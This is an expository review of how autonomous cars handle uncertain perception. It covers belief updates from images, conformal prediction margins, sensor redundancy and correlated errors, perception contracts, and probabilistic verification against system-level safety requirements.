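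Planners for real driving have to approximate. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) reports that these planners often divide continuous quantities into coarse steps and that many handle only one subtask. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) uses a shortcut that assumes the true state will become visible at the next step. The shortcut worked well enough in that study's experiments, but it overestimates how well the car will do. Because of that assumption, it also assigns no value to edging forward for a better view. Khonji and colleagues describe a search that discards plans that violate a chance constraint. The search does not always find the best remaining plan, and it gives no measure of how far its plan is from the best.

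### Beliefs from camera images

The update needs the probability of every observation in every state, but nobody can write down the probability of every possible picture of a red light. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) replace $O(z \mid s')$ with the output of an image classifier, $f(s' \mid z)$, which estimates how likely each state is given the image. If the car predicts a 90% chance of green and a 10% chance of yellow, and the classifier rates a blurred image as 60% yellow and 40% green, the updated probability of green is 86%. Schäfers and colleagues prove that this method gives the same belief as the standard update if the classifier's probabilities are exact.

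They tested the method at a simulated junction, using realistic images of traffic lights and an audio sensor for ambulances. The car was supposed to cross only on green and with no ambulance approaching. The method's average score was −3.57 (higher is better), compared with −3.32 for a planner that was always given the colour of the light and −15.4 for one that did not use the images. A planner that took the classifier's output as its belief did slightly better than the method, at −3.41. But it did much worse in another task where the classifier was less accurate (45.1 against the method's 56.6), because it could not use earlier observations to correct mistakes.

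The researchers then added noise that reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 40%. One version of the method ignores any image whose estimated uncertainty is above a threshold. Performance at the junction still fell more than in the other tasks, because the classifier was often highly confident but wrong about noisy images, and a threshold on uncertainty cannot catch such errors.

Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often things turn out to be true. Of all the lights that perception rates as green with 90% confidence, 90% should be green. The raw scores of neural networks are often not calibrated. Schäfers and colleagues corrected theirs with temperature scaling, which makes the scores more or less extreme without changing their order. But they had trained the classifier on clean images, and it was still overconfident on noisy ones. A chance constraint that used those scores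 could appear to hold with 99.9% probability when the real probability was far lower.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a set of measured errors instead of an assumed distribution. Applied to the following distance, it works like this:

1. Collect $N$ situations in which a separate, accurate instrument has measured the true gap.
2. For each one, calculate by how much perception overestimated the gap.
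3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. On the road, subtract that error from each perceived gap before making the distance check.

With 99 situations and a permitted failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest error. If it is 1.6 m, the car subtracts 1.6 m. A new error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the old ones, so the probability that it is no larger than the 90th is at least 90%. This is true for any distribution, including the one with the fat tail.

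The method needs data from at least 999 situations for a failure rate of 10⁻³, and from almost a billion for 10⁻⁹. With fewer situations, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so the method gives an infinite margin.

The guarantee also averages over the sets of situations that the engineers might have collected. With one particular set of 99, the true success rate could easily be anywhere between about 83% and 95%. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this with a stricter position in the list, chosen so that the collected data have a 99% chance of achieving the intended success rate.

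Dixit and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a four-legged robot that had to avoid chairs. Its perception system drew a box around each chair, and the boxes were sometimes too small or in the wrong place. The researchers treated a whole room as one sample. For each room, they calculated how much they had to enlarge the boxes to cover every chair from all the sampled positions that a planner might use. They did not just measure errors along the robot's usual routes, because enlarging the boxes changes the routes. The robot then sees the chairs from new positions, where the measured errors may not be representative.

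A safety target of 85% required enlarging the boxes by 0.73 m. Averaging the errors over positions instead gave only 0.02 m. The robot treated a place as occupied only if every view so far had marked it as occupied, which limited how much caution the larger boxes added. In 30 arrangements of chairs in a real room, the robot avoided a collision in 90% of trials with the larger boxes and in 50% with the averaged version. Three collisions in 30 trials are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 24%, so the result is consistent with the 85% target but does not confirm it. The method covers only stationary obstacles, and a failure rate of 15% would be unacceptable on a road.

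### Average and situation-specific coverage

The argument about positions in a list relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. If engineers collect their errors on dry days and the car then drives in the rain, the new errors may all belong near the end of the list. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulation in heavy rain, with a parked ambulance blocking part of the view, in which the perception system's confidence rose too late for the car to react safely. Successive camera frames are also a problem because they resemble each other, so a thousand frames from one drive contain far less information than a thousand separate drives.

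Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over situations. Suppose perception stays within its margin 99% of the time, and the car spends 90% of its time on open roads and 10% at junctions. Perception could then be within its margin 99.9% of the time on open roads but only 90.9% of the time at junctions, where a mistake is more likely to hurt someone.

Driving performance does vary in this way. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how driving models fail when their inputs are disturbed. Among the failures at stop signals, 11.8% were in the two most severe categories, compared with 8.8% at intersections and 2.9% in lane keeping. The study did not use conformal prediction, but its results show why a single average is a poor basis for a safety requirement. Engineers can calibrate each type of situation separately, but each type then needs its own data, and the car must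 recognise which type it is in. Dividing the situations more finely makes the guarantee more specific but leaves fewer examples of each. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10⁻³ for each of 50 types would take at least 49,950 examples.

### How much risk, and over what period?

Supporters of probabilistic specifications argue that cars have to accept some risk, and that a stated limit is better than a hidden one. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) notes that overly cautious safety filters can leave a robot stuck in a narrow passage even when a safe path exists. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls for vehicles that are "risk-averse, but not entirely risk-avoidant", and counts a perception failure as serious only if it makes the planned movement dangerous. *Risk-Constrained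 Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* points out that human drivers in dense traffic also accept some probability of violating a safety envelope. Khonji and colleagues add that a probability gives an operator or policymaker a meaningful way to decide how cautious the car should be.

A company is not justified in building a risk into every car it sells just because human drivers take that risk. A limit on the probability of a violation also ignores how bad the violation is. Being one centimetre too close counts the same as being ten metres too close, which is why *When and How Severely* reports severity separately. An overall limit can also hide who bears the risk. A car that performs worse around small children, like the one Bennaceur and colleagues tested, could still meet a limit averaged over all pedestrians.

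The period over which δ applies matters as much as its value. A car that checks its following distance ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it always drives at the shortest gap the rule allows, a δ of 10⁻³ per check means about 36 wrong decisions an hour. With δ = 10⁻⁹, it would make one in about 28,000 hours, but a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day would still make three or four a day. Most real gaps are longer than the minimum, so the actual figures would be lower. Errors also tend to persist across checks. If each error lasts four seconds, 40 wrong decisions make up one incident, so there are fewer incidents, but the lead car is more likely to brake hard during each one.

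A regulator could instead set a limit per hour and let the developer divide it among decisions. A limit of 10⁻⁵ violations an hour, shared equally among 36,000 checks, allows each check a violation probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Or the developer could allow more risk for a difficult merge and less for ordinary cruising. To convert the hourly limit into a limit on collisions, the developer would also need to know how often lead cars brake hard while the gap is too short.

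## Can a decision be more reliable than the perception behind it?

A limit on the probability of a wrong decision is useful only if the car can meet it with the perception it has. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein (2024) note that human drivers average considerably more than a million kilometres between accidents that injure someone, while in poor visibility, object detection rates often drop below two thirds and classification accuracy can fall below 90%. If every perception error led to a wrong decision, no current system would come close to being safe enough. They argue that a decision can be much more reliable than the detections it depends on, because it combines many of them and a single error often leaves the result unchanged.

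### An overtaking decision

Their analysis uses an *occupancy grid*, which divides the area around the car into cells and labels each cell with the kinds of object that perception detects there. A guard condition joins simple statements about cells, such as "this cell contains a car", with "and", "or" and "not". In their example, a car finds something blocking its lane and considers driving round it through the oncoming lane. It may do so only if two conditions hold:

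- **Necessary:** at least one of ten cells ahead in its own lane contains an obstacle of some kind.
- **Safe:** the oncoming lane contains no pedestrian within 20 cells ahead, no car between 4 cells behind and 40 ahead, and no motorcycle between 1 cell behind and 60 ahead.

The first condition tolerates many perception errors, such as mistaking a bin for a tyre or detecting only one corner of the obstacle. The second is more sensitive to them. The lane is five cells wide, so the condition combines 635 separate statements, and the car can overtake only if every one of them is "nothing there".

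Each condition has a perceived formula, which uses the perception system's output for each cell, and a ground-truth formula, which uses what is actually there. A *false positive* occurs when the perceived formula is true and the ground-truth formula is false, so the car overtakes when it should not. (The paper's printed definition reverses the two formulas, but its argument relies on the meaning given here.) The *true-positive rate* is how often the perceived formula is true when the ground-truth formula is true, so it measures availability.

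### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a pedestrian in the oncoming lane covers four cells, and perception misses each cell with probability 0.1, independently of the others. One detected cell is enough to stop the car from overtaking, so the car overlooks the pedestrian only if perception misses all four, which has probability 0.1⁴, or 10⁻⁴.

Combining the cells makes the decision to overtake much safer than a single detection, but also much less available, because a false alarm in any cell blocks it. If 500 empty cells must all read as empty and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The car would refuse to overtake in about two out of five cases when the lane was clear.

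### Same meaning, different error rates

Fränzle and Hein improve this balance by rewriting the guard condition. They call two formulas *W-equivalent* ("world equivalent") if their ground-truth versions agree in every situation that can occur on the real road. The two formulas may still differ when the car evaluates them on perceived data, because perceived data can include situations that are impossible in reality.

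For example, suppose pedestrians always cover a block of two by two cells. Then "no cell is occupied" and "no two touching cells are occupied" are true in exactly the same real situations. In a grid of 5 by 100 cells, 1,687 pairs of cells touch at a side or a corner, and the chance that both cells in a given pair raise a false alarm is one in a million. The error rates of the two conditions are very different:

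| Condition for overtaking | Refuses when the lane is clear | Overlooks the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| No cell reads as occupied | 39% | 0.01% |
| No two touching cells read as occupied | 0.17% | 0.37% |

The second condition makes the car far more useful, but it overlooks the pedestrian whenever perception detects fewer than two of the four cells.

Fränzle and Hein give a similar example with a flat obstacle on the road, which always covers exactly six of the 15 cells in front of the car. Perception detects 85% of occupied cells and wrongly reports an obstacle in 20% of empty ones. The guard reports an obstacle if at least $k$ cells read as occupied. For any $k$ from 1 to 6, this is correct on the real road, but the error rates vary widely:

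| Cells required ($k$) | Reports an obstacle when there is none | Reports an obstacle when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 83.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

A false report is the dangerous error here, because it could send the car into the oncoming lane for no reason. Requiring six cells instead of one makes false reports about 16 times rarer, bringing their rate to less than a third of the 20% false-report rate of an individual cell. The car still detects real obstacles about as reliably as it detects a single occupied cell.

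### Finding the best version

The general problem is to find the W-equivalent formula with the highest true-positive rate whose false-positive rate stays below a chosen cap. Among the six versions in the table, the best choice is $k$ = 5 for a cap of 20% and $k$ = 6 for a cap of 10%. None meets a cap of 5%.

Fränzle and Hein search all equivalent versions of the guard by starting from a table that lists every combination of cell readings and the guard's output for each. Some combinations cannot occur on the real road. For example, if it is impossible for only one of three statements to be true, three of the eight rows are impossible. Perception may still produce these combinations, and the designer can choose "yes" or "no" as the output for each. Each "yes" in the table adds one fixed amount to the true-positive rate and another to the false-positive rate, so standard integer-programming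 software can find the best set of outputs. If the software finds no solution, no equivalent guard can meet the cap.

The table doubles with every added statement, so twenty statements need about a million rows, and the overtaking example has far more than twenty. Fränzle and Hein propose grouping rows that have the same probabilities. They had not yet implemented the method, so their results come from formulas rather than from a car or a simulator.

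The rewriting also assumes that every dangerous obstacle in the environment covers at least six cells. The rule would ignore a dangerous obstacle that covered only four, even with perfect perception.

### When errors have a common cause

All these figures assume that errors in different cells are independent. But low sun may blind the camera to the whole pedestrian, or the detector may never have learned to recognise someone in a wheelchair. If such a shared cause makes the detector miss the pedestrian in all four cells 1% of the time, the car misses the pedestrian about 1% of the time instead of 0.01%. Each cell's error rate can still be 10%, so measuring cells one at a time would not reveal the difference.

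Fränzle and Hein state that their results improve exponentially on a finer grid. If the same pedestrian covered 16 cells, independent errors would reduce the chance of overlooking the pedestrian to 10⁻¹⁶. With the shared cause, the chance would stay at 1%, because smaller cells give the car no new information about the pedestrian.

False alarms can also be correlated. If each one fills a block of two by two cells, the original condition wrongly rejects a clear lane about 12% of the time instead of 39%. But the rewritten condition's rate rises from 0.17% to about 12%, so the rewriting no longer improves availability.

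Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that errors in neighbouring cells are likely to be related. They expect similar effects but leave the analysis to future work. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues (2023) prove limits on how often a guard's result is wrong, under an explicit "Independent Labelling Assumption". Errors can still cancel without independence, but how much this helps depends on how often they occur together.

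### Probably approximately correct sensing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also judge perception by the decisions it leads to. For the comfort of the ride, they require sensing to be *probably approximately correct*, a term they borrow from learning theory:

$$P\big(Q(s, \pi(\hat{s})) \ge Q(s, \pi(s)) - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $\hat{s}$ is the perceived state, $\pi$ is the rule that picks an action, and $Q(s,a)$ is a score for how good action $a$ is in state $s$. In words, the action the car chooses from its perceived state must almost always be nearly as good as the one it would choose with perfect perception.

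The size of a measurement error is a poor guide to whether sensing meets this requirement. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and a stationary vehicle is 150 m ahead. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is at the roadside. A sideways error of 5 m is only 3.3% of the distance, but it can make the car mistake one case for the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane.

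### Several sensors instead of a billion hours

The safety target is much stricter, at most 10⁻⁹ dangerous sensing mistakes an hour. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or a year of driving by 3.3 million cars. The proposed design instead uses three subsystems based on different technologies, which decide by majority vote whether the situation is dangerous. The system then makes a mistake only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake at once.

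The argument does not require perfect independence. It assumes that any two subsystems fail together at most $c$ times as often as they would if they were independent. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$, two particular subsystems both miss it with probability at most $cp^2$. There are three possible pairs, which gives $3cp^2$. False alarms add the same amount, so the total is at most

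$$6cp^2$$

With $p = 10^{-5}$ and $c = 1$, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem on the order of 10⁵ hours is enough. At that value of $p$, however, $c$ must not exceed about 1.7.

They argue that the sensors' errors are independent because the sensors fail for different physical reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar (the laser sensor), but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect objects that aren't there.

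Weast (2020), writing at Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes the argument with two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. He calculates that if each fails once in 10⁴ hours, both fail together once in 10⁸ hours. He counts any two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, which is cautious if failures last only seconds. But he simply assumes the channels are independent.

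Mobileye still relies on this reasoning, describing the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the probabilities for its camera subsystem and its radar-lidar subsystem. It has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy* page, each subsystem needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data first. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, add that the system must eliminate unreasonable risk as well as achieve a long average time between failures.

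### How much correlation is too much?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show how sensitive the saving is to correlation, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. If two subsystems each fail with a small probability $p$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

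With $p = 10^{-5}$ and a correlation of 0.01, the probability of a joint failure is about 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻¹⁰. In the RSS argument's terms, $c$ is about 1,000. Keeping $c$ below 1.7 would require a correlation of less than about 7 in a million.

A developer would also have to prove that the correlation is that low. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which removes the saving. A convincing physical argument for independence could replace some of that data, but it would have to rule out even very rare shared causes.

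They also measured the correlation between pairs of neural networks that classified small images. It was 0.58 for handwritten letters and 0.65 for photographs when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting values. Using different training data reduced the correlation, but changing the architecture made almost no difference. Giving the networks views of an object from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced it further, but not enough for the full saving. The numbers do not carry over to real vehicles, because these networks made far more mistakes than would be acceptable in a car, and views from different directions are less diverse than a camera and a radar.

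### Do cameras and lidar miss the same objects?

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and compared the results for 187,544 labelled objects. Their figures make it possible to check how many objects both detectors would miss if their errors were independent:

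| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Joint misses are more common than independence predicts at every distance, so both detectors' difficulty with distant objects does not fully explain the excess. Within 10 m, joint misses are 1.8 times as common as independence predicts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. If the same correlation applied to subsystems that failed once in 10⁵ hours, joint failures would be about 16,000 times as common as independence predicts. These data do not support that extrapolation, because rare failures may have different causes from common ones. Many of the missed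 objects also would not have affected how the car drove.

The second sensor still helps a great deal. Within 10 m, the lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed. But Cao and colleagues did not test radar or separate the results by weather, so their comparison does not cover the case where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have the strongest physical argument.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example in which two detectors each find 85% of vehicles, supporting a claim that only about 2% of vehicles are missed by both. The template pairs this claim with an analysis of test results to show that the detectors fail independently, and calls for more care when different algorithms use the same input.

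### The same error in successive frames

A car can also combine detections over time, but successive frames usually come from the same sensor looking at nearly the same scene. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a distant black car in KITTI, a public driving dataset, that a lidar detector lost for three frames and then detected again. They think the car's distance and its black paint, which absorbs laser light, probably caused the misses.

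Tracking software has to decide whether a car is still there when the detector misses it. Suppose the tracker gives a 99.9% probability that a car exists, and the detector then misses it three frames in a row. If the tracker assumes that the detector misses 5% of objects at random in each frame, three straight misses of a real car should be very rare, so the probability drops to 11%. If it instead assumes that a detector that misses a car in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next, the probability is still 87.5%. Motro and Ghosh built this kind of persistence into a tracker and improved its performance with all three detectors they tried.

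Tracking can make errors persist. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) notes that an object with a low tracking score is likely to have a low score at the next step, because the score changes gradually.

Filtering over time can work because, as Fränzle and Hein observe, correct detections tend to last longer than errors. How well it works depends on how long the errors last. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames at random, requiring three clear frames before overtaking reduces the chance of overlooking the pedestrian to 0.1%. But the rule does not help if a single miss lasts for dozens of frames, as it did in the nuScenes scene with the undetected lead vehicle.

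## What must perception guarantee for the whole car to be safe?

A detector can make many mistakes without affecting what the car does, but one missed pedestrian can be fatal. The people who build the perception system therefore need their own requirement, weaker than "make no mistakes" but strong enough that the whole car is safe if they meet it.

### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

The obvious requirement, "detect pedestrians correctly", is hard to turn into a formal rule about camera images because an engineer would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Hoss and colleagues report that rules can do this only partially. A rule that looks for two legs would miss someone in a wheelchair, and a looser rule about upright, person-sized shapes would accept a statue. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray note in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*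 that even reading handwritten digits is hard to specify formally.

Machine-learning engineers supply examples instead of a complete specification. A training set gives the right answer for every picture in it but not for any others. This conflicts with ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, which implicitly assumes that developers can specify everything a component should do.

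Czarnecki and Salay separate what perception should recognise from how well it should do so, for example at what range and how quickly. For the second part, Hu, Salay, Czarnecki, Chechik and others use human visual performance as the reference. If people can still pick out a pedestrian in a foggy photograph, the detector should too, so human judgements take the place of a definition. But matching human recognition may not give the controller what it needs. A detector could recognise cars as well as people do and still overestimate the gap to one by 3 m.

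### Errors that make an unsafe action look safe

A more useful requirement starts from the car's actions. PURSS, the version of RSS that allows for perceptual uncertainty, includes a criterion of this kind. Let $A(s)$ be the safe action set in the true state $s$, and $A(\hat{s})$ the set of actions that look safe in the perceived state $\hat{s}$. A perception error is potentially dangerous if

$$A(\hat{s}) \not\subseteq A(s)$$

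A perception error is dangerous when at least one action looks safe but isn't. In the car-following example, where the minimum gap is 40.4 m, reading a true gap of 39 m as 42 m is dangerous, but reading it as 36 m is not. At a true gap of 80 m, an error of 3 m in either direction makes no difference.

The danger is less clear-cut with ghost objects. A ghost pedestrian makes the car brake, which is dangerous only if braking is dangerous in the true state, perhaps because a lorry is following too closely. The criterion detects this danger only if the safe action set accounts for the traffic behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count misses and ghosts separately. A safety-critical miss occurs when a dangerous situation does not look dangerous, and a safety-critical ghost occurs when a harmless one does.

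The criterion also treats slight and deadly risks alike. Hoss and colleagues describe an earlier measure by Salay and others, *incurred severity*, which compares the worst harm that could follow from the action the car chooses based on the perceived state with the worst harm from the action it would choose based on the true state. Under this measure, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist matters only if the car drives less cautiously around cyclists. Calculating it requires knowing how the planner chooses its actions.

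Standard detection scores don't account for the planner. They match detections to labelled objects and average the results, so missing a parked car across the street can count as much as missing the car ahead. The matching can also hide dangerous errors. The nuScenes benchmark can accept a detection whose centre is up to 2 m from the real object's. If the true gap is 39 m and perception reports 40.9 m, the benchmark may count the detection as correct, even though the error makes the car keep going when it is too close.

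One alternative, the *planning KL divergence*, runs a learned planner twice, once on the labelled objects and once on the detector's output, and compares the probabilities the planner assigns to the route the human driver took. Ranking entries to the nuScenes detection challenge by this measure gives a significantly different order from ranking them by average precision. However, the measure depends on a particular planner, which learned to imitate human drivers, not to guarantee safety.

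### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* is a bound on what perception may output for each true state, chosen so that the controller stays safe whenever the bound holds. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, start with a set $R$ of safe states in which the controller could keep the car indefinitely if perception were perfect. The contract $M$ assigns a set of permitted outputs $M(x)$ to each true state $x$, and it must satisfy two conditions:

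- **Conformance:** $h(x,e) \in M(x)$ for every state $x$ in $R$ and every environment $e$ that the contract covers. Here $h(x,e)$ is what the real perception system outputs.
- **Correctness:** $f(x, g(y)) \in R$ for every state $x$ in $R$ and every permitted output $y$ in $M(x)$. Here $g$ is the controller, and $f$ gives the next state.

If both hold, a car that starts in $R$ stays there, because perception's output is always in the permitted set and every output in that set leads to another state in $R$.

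Suppose a car has to stay within 1 m of the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it sideways by half the offset it perceives. If the true offset is $x$ and the perceived offset is $y$, the next offset is $x - y/2$. Correctness then allows these outputs, with positive numbers meaning right of centre:

| True offset | Outputs that keep the car in its lane | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
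| 0 m | −2 m to 2 m | 2 m either way |
| 0.5 m | −1 m to 3 m | 1.5 m to the left, 2.5 m to the right |
| 1 m | 0 m to 4 m | 1 m to the left, 3 m to the right |

A single error limit for all positions would have to be 1 m, because the car can tolerate no more than that in the worst direction at the edge. The contract can allow larger errors elsewhere.

The table describes only what the controller can tolerate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) distinguishes contracts from such "weakest assumptions", which ignore the actual perception system. A contract must also include everything that perception outputs. If the car is 1 m to the right and perception sometimes reports 0.2 m to the left in fog, the controller steers further right and the car ends up at 1.1 m. No contract for this controller and this set $R$ can then cover fog. Engineers have to improve perception, change the controller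 or exclude fog from the operational design domain.

### Building a contract from data

Mitra's research group applied the idea to lane keeping in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021). The simulated vehicle, a small electric car called the Polaris GEM e2, found its lane with the neural network LaneNet. The researchers divided the possible states into regions and built a simplified, safe model of perception for each region.

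Miao and colleagues describe how the group builds such a contract, using data from the perception system to determine a linear formula for the permitted outputs in each region. For correctness, program analysis checks the controller against every output the contract permits, and can prove that the car will not leave its lane. The researchers test conformance rather than prove it, by comparing the contract with samples of what perception outputs in known states.

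The lane-keeping study also used heatmaps to examine how precise the simplified model was in each region. It asked how this precision depended on the choice of regions, the mix of environmental conditions and the safety requirement. The requirement can use different measures of tracking error. One is simply the distance $d$ from the lane centre. Another combines it with the heading error $\psi$:

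$$\left|\psi + \arctan\left(\frac{K d}{v}\right)\right|$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $K$ is a constant. A car that is off-centre but already steering back can have an error of zero by the second measure but not by the first. The choice of measure therefore changes which perception outputs are acceptable.

The regions matter because perception is often better in some states than in others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the same observation and uses conformal prediction with error bounds that depend on the state.

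### Running the contract backwards

A car cannot look up $M(x)$ while driving, because it does not know the true state $x$. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract. For each perception output $y$, they use the set of all true states that could have produced it:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x \mid y \in M(x)\}$$

This is an uncertainty set, and it always contains the true state if perception conforms to the contract. The correction module picks the riskiest state in the set that also lies in $R$, and the controller acts as if that were the true state. For the gap to the car ahead, the riskiest value is the shortest gap in the set.

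They prove that this keeps the car in $R$, provided that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. This is plausible for braking, but not always for steering. A car 0.9 m left of centre is closer to the edge than one 0.8 m right of centre, but a sharp turn to the right could keep the first in its lane and push the second out. Miao and colleagues measured risk by how close the car was to leaving its lane, hitting the car ahead or turning across the lane, and weighted these factors by trial and error to satisfy the condition.

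Calculating the inverse directly is difficult, so they trained a Bayesian neural network to estimate it. The network's weights are random, so running it repeatedly on the same perception output produces a range of possible true states. The data consisted of about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, in 20 kinds of weather and on three road shapes.

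The test combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, giving 54 cruise-control scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With real perception (LaneNet and the object detector YOLO), it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of fog and rain, it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, or 73%. The published results differ greatly between controllers:

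| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (aims at a point ahead) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (uses heading and distance from the lane centre) | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The perception software, roads and weather were the same in each row. The results probably differ because each controller takes the car through different states, so the perception software receives different images. If so, a conformance test run with one controller may provide little information about another.

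Miao and colleagues found that the true state had fallen outside the estimated set in all 12 remaining failures. The proof requires the set to contain the true state 100% of the time, but on data not used for training it did so 91.2% of the time. The 33 successes are therefore better treated as experimental results than as consequences of the theorem.

The correction cost little time. In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. (The comparison is not with the uncorrected car, which did not complete those scenarios safely.)

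### From detection rates to the probability of safe driving

If perception breaks a contract even occasionally, the contract does not show how safe the car still is. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, give this as a reason to use probabilities instead. The usual starting point is a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often a detector gives each answer for each kind of object.

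Badithela and colleagues use the confusion matrix to calculate the probability that the whole car meets its requirement. In their example, a car must stop before a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise. At each step, the detector classifies the scene and the controller adjusts the speed accordingly. The confusion matrix gives the probability of each classification, and therefore of each change in speed. Multiplying these probabilities along one possible approach to the crossing gives the probability of that approach. Adding the probabilities of all the approaches that meet the requirement gives the overall probability, which standard software can calculate.

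The result depends on what counts as a correct detection. They evaluated PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, on nuScenes. Their counts for objects within 10 m give these rates:

| What the detector has to get right | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The label of each pedestrian | 64% |
| Whether there are pedestrians in each patch about as wide as a car | 65% |
| Whether there are pedestrians anywhere within 10 m | 72% |

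(The last two rows use only places where pedestrians were the only labelled objects.)

The first version can be too strict, because a car that has to stop for a group does not need to detect every person in it. The last version is too lenient, because detecting someone behind the car counts as a success even if perception misses the person in front. Badithela and colleagues recommend dividing the surroundings the way the planner does, and the middle version approximates this.

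They also found that the detector that catches the most pedestrians does not always give the best overall result. Detecting more pedestrians usually means more false alarms, and in this example a needless stop also violates the requirement, so the finding is partly about availability as well as safety.

The calculation also works in reverse, from a requirement on the car to a requirement on the detector. Suppose the car is $d$ units from the crossing, with $d$ between 1 and 10, and must behave correctly towards a pedestrian with probability at least $0.99(1 - 0.1d)$. Simulations of the controller give a lower bound on this probability of $1.58p - 0.622$, where $p$ is the proportion of pedestrians detected. Combining the two gives

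$$p \ge 1.02 - 0.063d$$

with a minimum of 0.6 in any case. At a distance of 1 unit, the detector has to find about 96% of pedestrians. In return, the car is certain to behave correctly only 89% of the time. Even a perfect detector could not take the guarantee above 95.8%, because the straight line used as a lower bound is not exact.

The example shows how to derive a requirement on perception, but Badithela and colleagues say their results fall well short of the probabilities of 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that people often expect. They attribute this partly to using a single sensor and no tracking. The model also draws a new detection result at every step, so it does not represent a pedestrian whom the detector misses throughout the approach.

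### Separate figures for separate conditions

A confusion matrix that mixes different conditions may describe none of them well. Watson and colleagues studied TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. It estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The researchers built a separate model of perception for each condition and calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline. Each run had two parts of 20 steps, and the aircraft started centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

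| Lighting in the two parts | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Data from both pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for bright conditions and little more than half the true figure for dark ones. A requirement based on it could allow the aircraft to taxi in the dark when it should not.

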